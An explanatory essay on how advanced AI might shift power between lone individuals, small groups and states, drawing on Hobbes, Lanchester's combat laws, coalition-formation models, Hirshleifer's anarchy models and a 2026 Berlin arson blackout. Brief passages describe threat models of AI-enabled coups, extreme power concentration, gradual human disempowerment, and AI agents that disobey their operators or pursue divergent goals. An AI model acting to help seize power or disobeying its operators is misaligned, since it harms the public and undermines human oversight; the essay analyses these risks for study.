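# How advanced AI could change the balance of power between individuals and organised groups

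## What is being compared: power, groups and anarchy

For most of recorded history an organised group has been able to overpower a person acting alone, and in modern times the state has usually been the strongest group on its own territory. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change this by giving one person abilities that once required an organisation. It could also free rulers from their dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, or make it easier for large numbers of people to find one another, agree and defend themselves together. These possibilities would shift power in different directions, and people who argue about them often mean different things by "power". Economists who study conflict, scholars of international relations and political theorists developed most of the vocabulary for the comparison long before anyone applied it to AI.

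### Power and its four abilities

Power is the ability to get an outcome against resistance, so it always depends on what others can do. In *The Elements of Law*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes listed a person's powers (body and mind, then riches, office, friends and good luck) and concluded that, since one man's power hinders another's, power is just "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers cancel out, so two equally strong armies may both be formidable while neither has any power over the other. Power also depends on circumstances. In a passage of *Leviathan* reprinted in the online textbook chapter *Module 5*, Hobbes remarks that a good commander is worth much more in war than in peace.

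A single scale from weak to strong misses differences between kinds of power. The economist Kenneth Boulding distinguished destructive, productive and "integrative" power, which is the ability to create solidarity and so get people to act together. In *Reflections on Kenneth Boulding’s Three Faces of Power*, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch explains that Boulding thought no one kind is normally enough alone. Armies use threats, but they fight well only if the soldiers work as a team. The Pope has influence without an army. Gleditsch also criticises Boulding's book for choosing examples selectively and paying little attention to how each kind of power might be measured.

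Boulding's scheme has no separate category for defence, so a slightly different division of power is more useful for comparing individuals with groups. Destroying means taking away something that others value, for example by burning a cable, killing an official or wiping a database. Defending means keeping what one has when someone else tries to take it, whether by sheltering behind a wall or by staying out of sight. Ruling and holding means getting people to comply day after day and keeping that position when rivals want it. Producing and bargaining means making things that others want and trading them for what one wants.

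Destroying, defending and ruling make different demands. An arsonist has to succeed only once, at a place and time he chooses, while a defender who cannot hide has to succeed everywhere and all the time. A ruler needs thousands of people to cooperate in matters too small for anyone to threaten them over each one, so the solidarity and legitimacy Boulding describes matter much more for ruling than for arson.

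### A saboteur in Berlin

On 3 January 2026, arsonists burned a cable bridge in south-west Berlin. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that about 45,000 households (roughly 100,000 people) lost electricity, as did more than 2,200 businesses, including 74 care homes. It was the city's longest outage since 1945. The Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), a far-left network of small, independent cells, claimed the attack. A few people who had no army and held no office had caused an outcome that the capital of a rich country could not prevent.

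The attackers did not get to govern anyone, though, and few anti-capitalist militants would count the outcome as a success. The authorities kept working throughout. DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026) reported that soldiers fuelled emergency generators. The city kept swimming pools open around the clock so that people could shower and warm up, used buses as warming shelters and offered to cover hotel bills. The Vulkangruppe had said that it was attacking "the fossil fuel economy", but engineers finished a temporary repair on 7 January and the electricity was back within the week. According to Malay Mail's *Germany launches €1m reward hunt for far‑left group behind Berlin blackout* (2026), the German interior minister responded by offering a reward of one million euros and calling for wider police powers to use facial recognition and collect digital data.

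The fire did have a political effect. In July Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, gave up his party's lead candidacy for the September election because, according to ZDFheute's *Berlin*, continuing criticism of how he had communicated during the outage had drowned out everything else he wanted to talk about. He had at first not disclosed that he played tennis for an hour on the day of the attack. Counting only soldiers and weapons would miss this kind of influence. But it was up to parties and voters to choose a successor. OSW saw the benefit going to the senator who had managed the relief effort and to the AfD, a right-wing party near the opposite end of German politics from the Vulkangruppe.

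The group's only protection was concealment, which worked for a long time. The network had been active since 2011, and in January OSW could still write that the police had detained no suspects for this attack or the earlier ones. By July, according to a *Welt am Sonntag* report relayed in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026), federal police had identified suspects for the January fire, and investigators had identified four more, aged 28 to 36, for a similar attack in September 2025. These suspects may not be convicted. But even successful hiding limits what a group can do, because someone who wants to rule has to be findable by taxpayers, petitioners and rivals.

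A harder case is a group that could black out the city whenever it liked. Such a group might demand payment in return for stopping. It would then need a safe way to collect the payment, and the city would need a reason to believe that paying would end the attacks. Making such demands would bring the group closer to ruling, but would also expose it to everyone who would rather catch it than pay.

### Individuals, small groups and large coalitions

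An individual is one person acting with whatever they own, including tools. A small group is a few to a few dozen people who can agree face to face, such as a ship's crew, a start-up or a circle of plotters. A coalition is any set of people who pool resources and act together. Most members of a large coalition never meet, so it needs rules, officers, pay or a shared belief to hold it together. Small groups and large coalitions differ in how their members reach agreement, but not necessarily in strength, since twenty people with a very large budget can outmatch a town.

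*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a test for what counts as an actor in society: others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and be unable to get around it easily. A market fails the test, according to the paper, because nobody can trace what it does back to one organised decision-maker. Something can be big without being a coalition, as when millions of buyers ruin a company without ever having acted together.

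Large coalitions keep their members in line in different ways. The peace-studies site Irenees, summarising Boulding, says political and military institutions rely mainly on threats ("do what I want or I will do something you don't want"). It says firms rely mainly on exchange, and families and churches on loyalty and respect. Mass movements also rely mainly on loyalty and respect. No coalition uses only one method. A state also has to pay its suppliers and needs some legitimacy, and a firm will not function properly if its staff have lost all morale. But because the mix differs, they fail in different ways. A state is in trouble when soldiers and officials stop obeying, a firm when it can no longer pay, and a movement when people stop believing in it or stop turning up.

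A coalition looks like a single actor only from the outside. Diplomats talk about what a government "decides", even when factions and offices inside it have fought over the decision for months. A technology can therefore strengthen a state against its neighbours while also strengthening one faction against everyone else inside the state. An argument about "the state" gaining power may refer to either change.

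### Anarchy without disorder

Anarchy is a situation in which no common authority can enforce rules on the parties. It describes a relation between particular parties, so people can live under a government at home while their country is in anarchy with other countries. France and Brazil each have police and courts, but no authority can enforce rules on both countries.

In everyday speech "anarchy" means chaos, and some serious writers have used it that way. According to a Liberty Fund essay (2013), the economist James Buchanan, who broadly agreed with Hobbes that property would be insecure without a government, often used the word in the dictionary sense that includes disorder. This usage settles by definition whether people without a ruler end up in chaos, which ought to be a question for evidence.

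Order can be defined separately from government. The anthropologist Lee Cronk (1988) quotes Friedrich Hayek's definition: a state of affairs is orderly if knowing part of it lets people form correct expectations about the rest. A newcomer finds a society chaotic until he learns what the locals will do and can make plans. Because anarchy concerns who can enforce rules rather than whether expectations come true, a society can be orderly or disorderly with or without a government. Merchants from countries that share no court can trade predictably for generations, while people under a capricious dictator have a government but little idea of what will happen to them next week.

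In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer uses "anarchy" in this narrower sense, to mean a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. He considers it a spontaneous but fragile order. It can turn into hierarchy, when someone wins and rules the others, or dissolve into what he calls amorphy, which has no settled form.

### When everyone gets the same tool

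Suppose a large coalition has 1,000 members and a small group has 10, and each member contributes one unit of strength. The coalition is 100 times as strong as the group. If both sides then get a tool that makes everyone ten times as strong, the group has 100 units, as much as a hundred people had before, and the coalition has 10,000. The group is much stronger in absolute terms, but its strength relative to the coalition is unchanged.

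Tools seldom work so evenly. These are invented numbers for the same two sides:

| What the tool does | Large coalition | Small group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,000 | 10 | 100 to 1 |
| Multiplies everyone by 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 to 1 |
| Multiplies by 50 for a side that gives up 500 units to buy the best version, by 10 otherwise | 25,000 | 100 | 250 to 1 |
| Multiplies by 1, plus 1 more for every 100 members | 11,000 | 11 | 1,000 to 1 |
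| Multiplies experts by 20 and beginners by 5, and only the coalition has experts | 20,000 | 50 | 400 to 1 |
| Adds 100 units to each side | 1,100 | 110 | 10 to 1 |

A multiplier that grows with money, headcount or skill favours whoever was already ahead. The last row shows the opposite case, a tool that supplies a fixed ability, such as competent legal or medical advice. It helps people who had none the most, because a large organisation already employs lawyers and doctors. Much of the disagreement about AI is about which of these rows it resembles.

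There are two complications. First, Hobbes's "excess", taken literally, is a difference, and a tool that makes everyone ten times stronger raises the difference from 990 to 9,900 while leaving the ratio unchanged. Some contests depend on the ratio and others on the difference. Second, absolute gains matter whenever a task has a fixed threshold. If disabling a substation takes 50 units, the small group can now do it when it couldn't before, even though the police are ten times stronger too. An evenly shared tool can therefore lead to more destruction, or make everybody richer, without changing who has power over whom.

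80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a careers-advice organisation, argues that AI will increase power unevenly. Big undertakings have needed big workforces (130,000 people for the Manhattan Project at its peak, 1.5 million to run Amazon), and anyone who needs that many people must also persuade them that the project is at least acceptable. AI workforces could remove both needs, which would favour small groups. The profile also argues that the gains go mostly to those with the best systems, and companies already use some models that they have not released to the public. It concedes that strong commercial competition could instead even out differences in ability by giving ordinary customers better and better models. This argument is about where the technology is heading, and the present gap between the best private and public systems would have to be measured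 separately.

### The AI terms and the rival answers

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer cannot take it back. Compute is the computing capacity needed to train and run models. It costs money, which is one reason to expect AI to resemble the third row of the table. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks of many steps on someone's behalf. Evaluators often rate agents by the length of task they can manage. They time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which the agent still succeeds half the time. An intent-aligned system is one that tries to do what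 its operator wants, whether the operator is a hospital or the Vulkangruppe.

Researchers and commentators disagree about who will gain power from advanced AI. The economist Samuel Hammond expects it to strengthen individuals and private groups faster than governments can adapt, perhaps so fast that the state cannot survive in its present form. 80,000 Hours puts more weight on gains by the few firms and governments that hold the best systems. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, worries about AI-enabled coups, in which a handful of insiders at those organisations seize control without needing many followers. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about voluntary cooperation. He thinks that if agents negotiate on people's behalf, Coasean bargaining (settling conflicts by private deals) might become easy enough for ordinary use. Parra-Orlandoni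 and colleagues think that some AI systems already deserve to count as actors alongside people, states and enterprises. A related but more pessimistic view, gradual disempowerment, is that humans will lose influence bit by bit as AI systems take over the work that used to give them a say.

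## Why coalitions overpower individuals

The arsonists who blacked out part of Berlin could harm a city of millions without being able to rule it. Hobbes based his political theory on a similar difference between the power to harm people and the power to rule them. He thought people were roughly equal in their ability to kill one another, but that a large group acting as one had far more power than any of its members. Researchers studying combat and alliances have since quantified both ideas, though some of their figures are better supported than others.

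### The weakest can kill the strongest

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes observes that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining others who face the same danger. He considers minds even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone gains equally over time. People of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house must then expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty, and those who take it face the same danger from the next group.

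Hobbes argues that because waiting for this to happen is risky, the reasonable course is to strike first and subdue as many people as possible until no one left is powerful enough to be dangerous. People who would be content with what they have must do the same, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and grow stronger by it. He concludes that people without a common power over them are at war. By war he means a standing readiness to fight, much as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days.

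Hobbes concludes more than his premise supports. A poisoner who kills a king does not acquire the king's army, and he is also vulnerable when he sleeps. Striking first is reasonable only if it works better than defending oneself or being able to retaliate. Hobbes's own example of kings is awkward for his argument. Kings have no ruler above them and face one another like gladiators, with forts, guns and spies, but he grants that their subjects go on working and escape the misery he predicts for individuals without a ruler.

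Hobbes argues that the weak can kill the strong either by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Only joining with others can keep protecting them afterwards, and Hobbes sets demanding conditions for it. A few allies give little security, because one or two extra people can decide a small fight, which tempts the other side to attack. How many allies are enough depends on the enemy. Even a large group is useless without agreement, because people who each follow their own judgement get in one another's way, and "a very few that agree together" can subdue them. Uniting for a single war isn't enough either, since allies fall out once the enemy has gone. His remedy is for everyone to authorise one person or assembly to decide for all of them. He ranks the combined power of most people, united by consent in one person who can direct it, as the greatest human power.

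Field's *Hobbes and the Question of Power* argues that Hobbes first treated power as something individuals have and that can be added together, but later gave up this view. In his early texts, an individual's power consists of natural faculties, whereas in the later ones it depends on society from the start. A general, for example, is powerful mostly because other people are ready to obey him, and he can lose that power overnight without becoming any weaker or less intelligent.

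### One against five

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester tried to work out how much a force gains from its numbers. He began with sword fighting, where men usually fight one on one while the rest wait behind the line. Under this linear law, a side's strength is its number of fighters multiplied by how effective each one is.

Guns change the calculation because everyone within range can fire at the same target. Let b and r be the numbers of blue and red fighters, and let M and N be the effectiveness of each blue and each red fighter. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

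db/dt = −N r  and  dr/dt = −M b

Dividing one equation by the other gives M b db = N r dr, so M b² − N r² stays constant throughout the fight. If this value is positive, blue wins. If it is zero, the two sides wipe each other out. A side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each fighter multiplied by the *square* of the number of fighters, which is why this is called the square law.

Under the linear law, one person fighting five has to get through five duels, so he must be 5 times as effective as each opponent to draw. Under the square law he must be 25 times as effective, because he takes five times as much fire as in a duel and has to put five opponents out of action before it stops, and these two disadvantages multiply. Against a hundred people, the figures are 100 and 10,000.

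Lanchester warned that a law built on averages is inexact for very small numbers. The figure of 25 assumes that the lone fighter weakens gradually as he takes hits. If everyone instead fights at full strength until they drop, he faces five attackers, then four, three, two and one. That adds up to 15 times the fire of a single duel, so he needs to be 15 times as effective, which is still three times what the linear law requires.

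Under the square law, an army also gains an advantage by fighting its opponents separately. In Lanchester's example, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that it meets one after the other, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies combine first, their strength is nearly twice that of the larger one.

The linear law can apply instead of the square law even when both sides have guns. If soldiers fire into an area without seeing individual targets, a bigger force gives the enemy more people to hit, which cancels the benefit of its extra guns. Narrow ground has a similar effect. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023) found that small armies of strong fighters did better in complex surroundings, both in simulated battles and with real ants. One of the researchers, Dr Lymbery, explains in *Ant wars*,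 a page from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, that large armies find it harder to surround opponents in tunnels and alleyways. A lone person who can hide, or who can make five opponents come through a door one at a time, can be much less exceptional and still win.

### How well the laws fit real battles

The early tests were encouraging. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes a classic study of the 1945 battle for the Pacific island of Iwo Jima that found a reasonable fit between calculated and actual American casualties. In a study of Korean War battles, simulated losses came within 1 to 13 per cent of the real ones, but only when the simulated units had to follow the real units' tactics.

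Later tests have given the laws little support. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests in a row, on data sets the institute had developed, in which researchers could not establish the square law and "really could not establish" the linear law either. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fits the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, one of the battles that researchers have examined most.

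The other is Kursk, fought between Germany and the Soviet Union in 1943. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews an analysis that counted only the troops fighting on each day. The linear law accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in losses and the square law for 29 per cent. When the analysts split the battle into phases, such as attacking prepared defences or withdrawing, both laws accounted for about 80 per cent. But so did a model that ignored troop numbers and used only the average losses for each phase. The type of fighting on a given day therefore seems to have mattered as much as the size of the army.

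Pincombe and colleagues then tested the Kursk figures and found that the ratio of losses moved in the opposite direction from what the square law predicts. This is partly because commanders send more troops where they expect more resistance, so large forces and heavy losses occur together. A more basic problem is that the square law assumes every extra soldier adds fire, which apparently wasn't true at Kursk. Ammunition records show that on most days of the battle, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many soldiers they had.

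So the laws forecast campaigns poorly, but they still help show that a group's advantage depends on whether its members can all act against the same target at once. Five people surrounding one person in an open field come much closer to meeting that condition than an army spread over a front, where most soldiers cannot reach most of the enemy.

### Which coalitions hold together

Lanchester assumed that the two sides had already formed. Five people who could beat a sixth may still disagree over who gets what, and if each expects the others to betray him, they may never combine. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled which coalitions hold together despite this distrust.

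In one model of coalition formation, each player has a known amount of power. In the simplest version, any group with more than half of the current players' total power can expel everyone else. Those who remain can share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each player prefers weaker partners to stronger ones, as long as the coalition lasts. Nobody can make a binding promise, so the survivors may then expel one another. A coalition therefore lasts only if no smaller group within it could expel the others and then last itself.

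When two players have unequal power, the stronger one expels the weaker. This threat can hold a group of three together. Suppose three players have powers 3, 4 and 5. Any two together are stronger than the third, but if players 4 and 5 expel player 3, player 5 will then expel player 4. Player 4 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of any other pair refuses for the same reason, so all three stay together.

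If a player with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22, and the three weaker players can expel him because they have 12 between them. He might try to win two of them over, but he outweighs any two combined (the strongest pair has 9) and would turn on them afterwards. They refuse, so the most powerful player loses. If the spoils are proportional to power, his expulsion raises player 5's share from 5/22, about 23 per cent, to 5/12, about 42 per cent.

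If the strongest player has a power of 13 instead of 10, the result reverses. He outweighs the other three together, expels them and rules alone. Being the strongest is a liability only while the others can combine against him. Even when the others' total power exceeds his, the strongest player does not always lose. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the lasting coalition is 4, 7 and 10, and the weakest player is out. The three weakest cannot combine against 10, because 7 outweighs 2 and 4 together and would then expel them both.

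The model assumes that the winners of a fight lose nothing and that everyone knows everyone else's strength. It also gives each person a fixed amount of power, which nobody has if power depends on other people's obedience, as it does in Hobbes's later work. Finally, it leaves out the free-rider problem that the economist Mancur Olson made famous. Somebody has to propose the alliance and take the first risk, and each member would rather leave that to the others.

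### Foragers who keep bosses down

Something like the alliance of 3, 4 and 5 appears in ethnographies of hunter-gatherers. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) asked why so many of these groups have no boss, when chimpanzees and most larger human societies do. He argued that they have an upside-down hierarchy, in which ordinary members act together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

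Boehm surveyed published accounts of several dozen small-scale societies and collected the methods people used to stop anyone dominating them. They criticised or laughed at a man who acted superior. If that failed, they ignored his orders or moved away from him, and in extreme cases they drove him out or killed him. Richard Lee recorded well-known examples during his fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari. When a hunter brought in a large animal, the others complained about how thin it was because, as one man told Lee, a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief. Lee also recorded the death of a man named /Twi, who had killed three people. The community ambushed him in daylight and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, both men and women stabbed his body with spears so that everyone shared responsibility.

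Other anthropologists doubt how much the account explains. James Woodburn (1982), in *Egalitarian Societies*, had already put more emphasis on foragers' way of life to explain their equality: people who eat what they find within days, own little and can leave whenever they like are hard to boss around even without organised resistance. David Graeber and David Wengrow (2021), in *The Dawn of Everything*, accept that foragers think deliberately about how to avoid domination, but reject Boehm's assumption that nearly all humans lived as equals until farming began. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, likewise argue that some ancient foragers probably lived in large, settled and unequal groups, so recent nomads are a poor guide to ancient foragers as a whole. The evidence also has a selection problem, because ethnographers who visit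 an egalitarian band hear about the bullies it stopped, while a band that failed to stop one may no longer count as egalitarian.

Boehm's account of nomadic bands, even if correct, concerns small groups whose members know one another well. Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, gives a reason to expect a different outcome in large societies. In his model, families build up power over generations, which improves their chances of winning each contest over resources. Competition pushes the families towards equality in small societies, but in large enough ones it leaves power with one family or a few. Extra power is worth most in a contest between near-equals, so a family that has fallen behind has less reason to keep investing in power and falls further behind. However, each family in the model fights for itself, so the model does not show what happens when members of a large society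 combine against the strongest, as Boehm's foragers do in their bands.

### One person with many agents

A person who commands many AI agents has some of the advantages of a group without needing anyone's agreement. Hobbes argued that people, unlike bees and ants, cannot live together without government, partly because they compete for honour and many of them think they could run things better. He thought that bees agree by nature, while people agree only by covenant and need a power over them to make it last. Agents that reliably do what their operator wants would be closer to the bees. Some agents do not obey, but when they do, they all follow one person's judgement, which Hobbes thought a multitude could do only under a sovereign.

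*AGIs as collectives*, an essay about future AI systems with general abilities like a person's, points out that developers will have strong incentives to make many copies of such a system. It adds that even identical copies would need structures and norms for sharing information to work together, but that these are much easier to redesign than a brain. However, members of the collective might have different goals that push it in different directions.

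How much of an advantage in numbers agents give their owner depends on what an opponent has to do to stop them. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner who fires as effectively as sixteen riflemen. Under the square law he can replace only four, because the enemy concentrates on him the fire it would have spread over four men, so he lasts a quarter as long. Sixteen agents are like the machine gun if opponents can stop them all by arresting their owner or closing the one account he uses to run them. In this idealised model, the owner then matches only four opponents who are each as effective as one agent. If opponents have to find and stop every agent separately, he matches sixteen. The square law described the Battle of Kursk poorly, so only the direction of this difference deserves much trust.

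AI agents probably help a lone person most by supplying specialised skills. A plotter who needed an accountant or a programmer used to have to recruit one, and every recruit was another person who might refuse or go to the police. But many copies of one model are less varied than the same number of people. If the model has no information about how a particular factory runs, adding copies will not supply it, whereas one of a hundred recruits might have worked there.

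AI agents have more *endurance* than their owner. They can work all night for months, but the owner sleeps, falls ill and can go to prison. Without the owner, there may be nobody to give the agents instructions or pay the bills. A group can replace a member who drops out. States and churches have outlived their founders, which gives people a reason to keep dealing with them that no individual can offer.

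Agents do not give an individual the *pooled resources* of a group, because somebody has to pay for the computing they run on. A rich person can afford more agents than a poor one, but a thousand people with equal savings can together rent a thousand times as much computing as any one of them. Agents might earn money for their owner, although a group's agents could do the same for the group.

AI agents are least able to supply *legitimacy*. They cannot vote for their owner, and if they write ten thousand letters supporting him, officials will ignore the letters once they discover that no real supporters are behind them. Lacking legitimacy hardly matters to an arsonist or to someone who only wants to defend what he has, but someone who wants to rule must still win people over himself, however many agents he has.

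How agents change the balance of power also depends on who else has them. In the coalition model, the strongest of the four players has a power of 10 and the other three have 12 between them, so they expel him. If only he has agents, and they raise his power to 13, he rules alone. If agents raise everyone's power by 30 per cent, the other three have 15.6 between them and can still expel him, but they would have to find one another and agree before he acted, while he could act without consulting anyone.

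## When rivals without a ruler stay in balance

In the coalition model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, a player who loses is gone for good and the winners use up no resources in the fight. Many real rivals instead coexist for generations, each using its own territory and guarding it from the others, although no higher authority can enforce the borders. Jack Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* examines when such an arrangement lasts. It opens with cases that he thought had something in common: countries struggling over the world's resources, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, Californian gold miners and the claim jumpers who tried to take their plots, animals defending territories, and male elephant seals fighting over females.

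### Producing and fighting

Each party in Hirshleifer's model divides its resources between producing and fighting, which includes both defending what it has and seizing what others have. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) credits Winston Bush with the pioneering article on this trade-off, written in 1972. Bush concluded that people without a government spend so much on preying on one another that everyone ends up worse off. Hirshleifer later added the question of whether the fighting settles at a steady level or one side ends up with everything.

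To answer it he needed a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its share of the prize. If F1 and F2 are the two efforts and p1 and p2 the two shares, then

p1/p2 = (F1/F2)^m

The shares can also stand for each side's chance of winning the whole prize. The exponent m, the decisiveness of fighting, measures how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in the result. Equal efforts always give equal shares. If one side makes twice the effort of the other, its share is 59 per cent when m is 0.5, 67 per cent when m is 1 and 89 per cent when m is 3.

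Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that when m is below 1, each extra unit of effort gains less than the one before. When m is above 1, each extra unit at first gains more than the one before. Lanchester's combat equations correspond to the extreme case of an infinite m, because in them the stronger force is certain to win however small its advantage.

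### Why m has to be below 1

Winners fight the next round with what they won in the last one. Let f1 and f2 be the fractions of their resources that the two sides spend on fighting. A side's effort is then this fraction multiplied by the resources it holds, and the resources it holds depend on its share. Putting this into the formula gives

p1/p2 = (f1/f2)^m × (p1/p2)^m

The share ratio now appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives the division at which the two sides could settle:

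p1/p2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1−m))

When m is 0.5, the new exponent is 1, so a side that spends twice as large a fraction on fighting as its rival ends up with twice the resources. The same side ends up with 16 times as much when m is 0.8 and the exponent is 4, and 512 times as much when m is 0.9. The exponent grows without limit as m approaches 1. When m is above 1, the exponent is negative and the division given by the formula is unstable, so the slightest disturbance moves the two sides further away from it.

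Suppose each side always spends the same fraction of its resources on fighting, but one starts with twice as much as the other. If m is 0.5, the stronger side's advantage shrinks from 2 times to 1.41 times after one round, then to 1.19 and 1.09. If m is 1, the advantage stays at 2. If m is 1.5, it grows to 2.8, then 4.8, then 10.4, and the weaker side soon has almost nothing. Balance therefore requires m to be below 1.

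### How much the balance costs

A stable balance can still leave every rival badly off. Suppose N equal rivals each produce output in proportion to the effort they put into production. A rival that fights more gets a larger share of the resources but has less left to produce with. Its income is proportional to (1 − f)p, where p is its share of the resources and f is the fraction of that share it spends on fighting.

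Write k for the exponent m/(1−m). Raising f by a small amount raises the share at a proportional rate of k(1 − p)/f and lowers production at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − f). The party does best where these two rates are equal. Since equal rivals all make the same choice, each has a share of 1/N, and solving the equation gives

f = m(N − 1)/(N − m)

If the resources could yield 100 units of income when nobody fought, each party is left with 100(1 − m)/(N − m).

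| Rivals | Decisiveness (m) | Fraction spent on fighting | Income of each party | Income of each if nobody fought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 33.3 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 82% | 9.1 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 47% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 89% | 1.1 | 10 |

This fighting leaves each party with the same share it would have had without it. But a party that stopped alone would lose its share to the others. Weapons bought for defence can also look to a neighbour like preparations for attack, a problem that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma.

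Ten rivals have so little in the table partly because they divide the same 100 units as two rivals. If each newcomer instead brought 50 units of its own, ten rivals would have 26 each at a decisiveness of 0.5, not far below the 33 that two rivals have. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) studies a different model, in which newcomers also add to production and everyone fights over the pooled output. In that model, fighting per person rises with the number of people and with decisiveness, but it levels off because fighting is only worthwhile if somebody produces something to fight over.

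### Minimum income and the two kinds of breakdown

*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* sets two conditions for this balance. Decisiveness must be low, and every party must have enough income to survive. If each party needs at least 10 units in the example above, five rivals can survive when m is 0.5, two when it is 0.8, and only one when it is 0.9. The income condition can therefore fail well before m reaches 1.

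Anarchy can turn into hierarchy through conquest, or because the parties accept a common ruler to stop the waste. Powell and Stringham describe two thinkers who expected hierarchy to emerge. Gordon Tullock thought the people best at using force would overpower the weak and impose a government, which might leave everyone better off by stopping the rest from fighting. Robert Nozick expected one of several competing private protection agencies to become dominant and turn into a minimal state.

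The other possibility is amorphy, in which nobody holds any resources for long. Biologists distinguish animals that defend resources from animals that consume what they find as they move. Fish in the open sea do not defend territories, because their food does not stay in one place. They still compete, since one fish cannot eat what another has already eaten, but they have no borders to keep in balance. A human society could end up in a similar state if guarding a field took more resources than the field could yield.

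### Where the threshold may be wrong

Hirshleifer treats each rival as a single decision-maker. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) replaces these rivals with groups whose members would each rather leave the fighting to the others. Fighting and production then stay in equilibrium even when decisiveness, m, is well above 1 and the income requirements are strict. As m rises, the balance gradually becomes easier to upset but does not suddenly collapse.

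In Hausken's 2005 models, this reluctance can be strong. When two groups of ten fight over a prize of fixed size, members put 180 times as much effort into fighting one another for a share as into fighting the other group. When they fight over what they produce, the two efforts are almost equal. Free-riding, usually considered a weakness of groups, here holds back the escalation that would otherwise destroy one of them.

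The ratio formula may also be wrong for some conflicts. Under it, a party that spends nothing on fighting loses everything to an opponent who spends anything at all, so complete disarmament cannot last. In 1989 Hirshleifer considered an alternative in which the result depends on the *difference* between the two efforts. He expects the ratio formula to suit an open battlefield where everyone has full information, and the difference formula to suit conflicts in which the losers have places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted.

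The difference formula allows for both peace and surrender. In one example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends about 66 on fighting and takes 93 per cent of the prize, while the second does best by not fighting and keeping the remaining 7 per cent. If both value the prize at 100, neither fights and each keeps half.

Neither formula includes what the parties expect of one another. In *War or peace?*, individuals start without common knowledge of their situation and change their behaviour as they learn from repeated encounters. They settle into peace or war depending on how they start. A small percentage of "dominators" can be enough to cause war, because people who would have preferred to be nice gradually imitate the nasty few. Hobbes made a similar argument about people who enjoy conquest for its own sake.

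Michael Taylor, whose work Powell and Stringham also survey, was more hopeful about repeated encounters. He argued that people can keep cooperating without a ruler if each cooperates only as long as the others do, and if the long-run benefits outweigh what anyone could gain by cheating once. Two societies where fighting is equally decisive could therefore end up in very different conditions.

### Why the poorer side can gain

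In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer or larger rivals, because they have good reason to fight harder. A poor party gives up little production when it arms, and it can gain a share of what the rich party produces.

Suppose both sides put everything they produce into a common pool and divide it by fighting. The rich side starts with 160 units of resources, or 80 per cent of the total, and the poor side starts with 40. If m is 1, the poor side does best by putting all 40 units into fighting. The rich side does best by putting about 49 units into fighting and producing with the other 111. The rich side then gets only 55 per cent of the pool. The poor side gets an income of 49, more than the 40 it could have produced in peace.

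If m is 4, the rich side puts about 61 units into fighting and takes 85 per cent of the pool, so its share grows. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when decisiveness is high enough. He thought the paradox could explain, among other things, why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

The example depends on all of the rich side's output going into the pool. If the rich side could protect half of it, the poor side would have less to gain by fighting. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) finds a further limit by modelling people who fight over resources inside a group while the group is also in conflict with outsiders. In that model, the paradox holds for the internal conflict but not for the external one. A small country facing a large one therefore has less reason to rely on the paradox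 than a poor faction at home does.

### States that balance and states that pay

Countries are the rivals without a ruler that scholars have studied most. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that balances of power form among countries whether or not anyone intends it. He assumed only that countries have no authority above them and want at least to survive. A country that fears a stronger one can build up its own forces or look for allies. Waltz expected weaker countries, when they are free to choose, to join the weaker side, because the strongest country is the one that threatens them.

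History offers examples for and against this. European powers formed one coalition after another against Napoleon until they defeated him. In ancient China, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals one by one by 221 BC, although they had often tried to ally against it. Waltz described a tendency and did not claim that every balance would hold.

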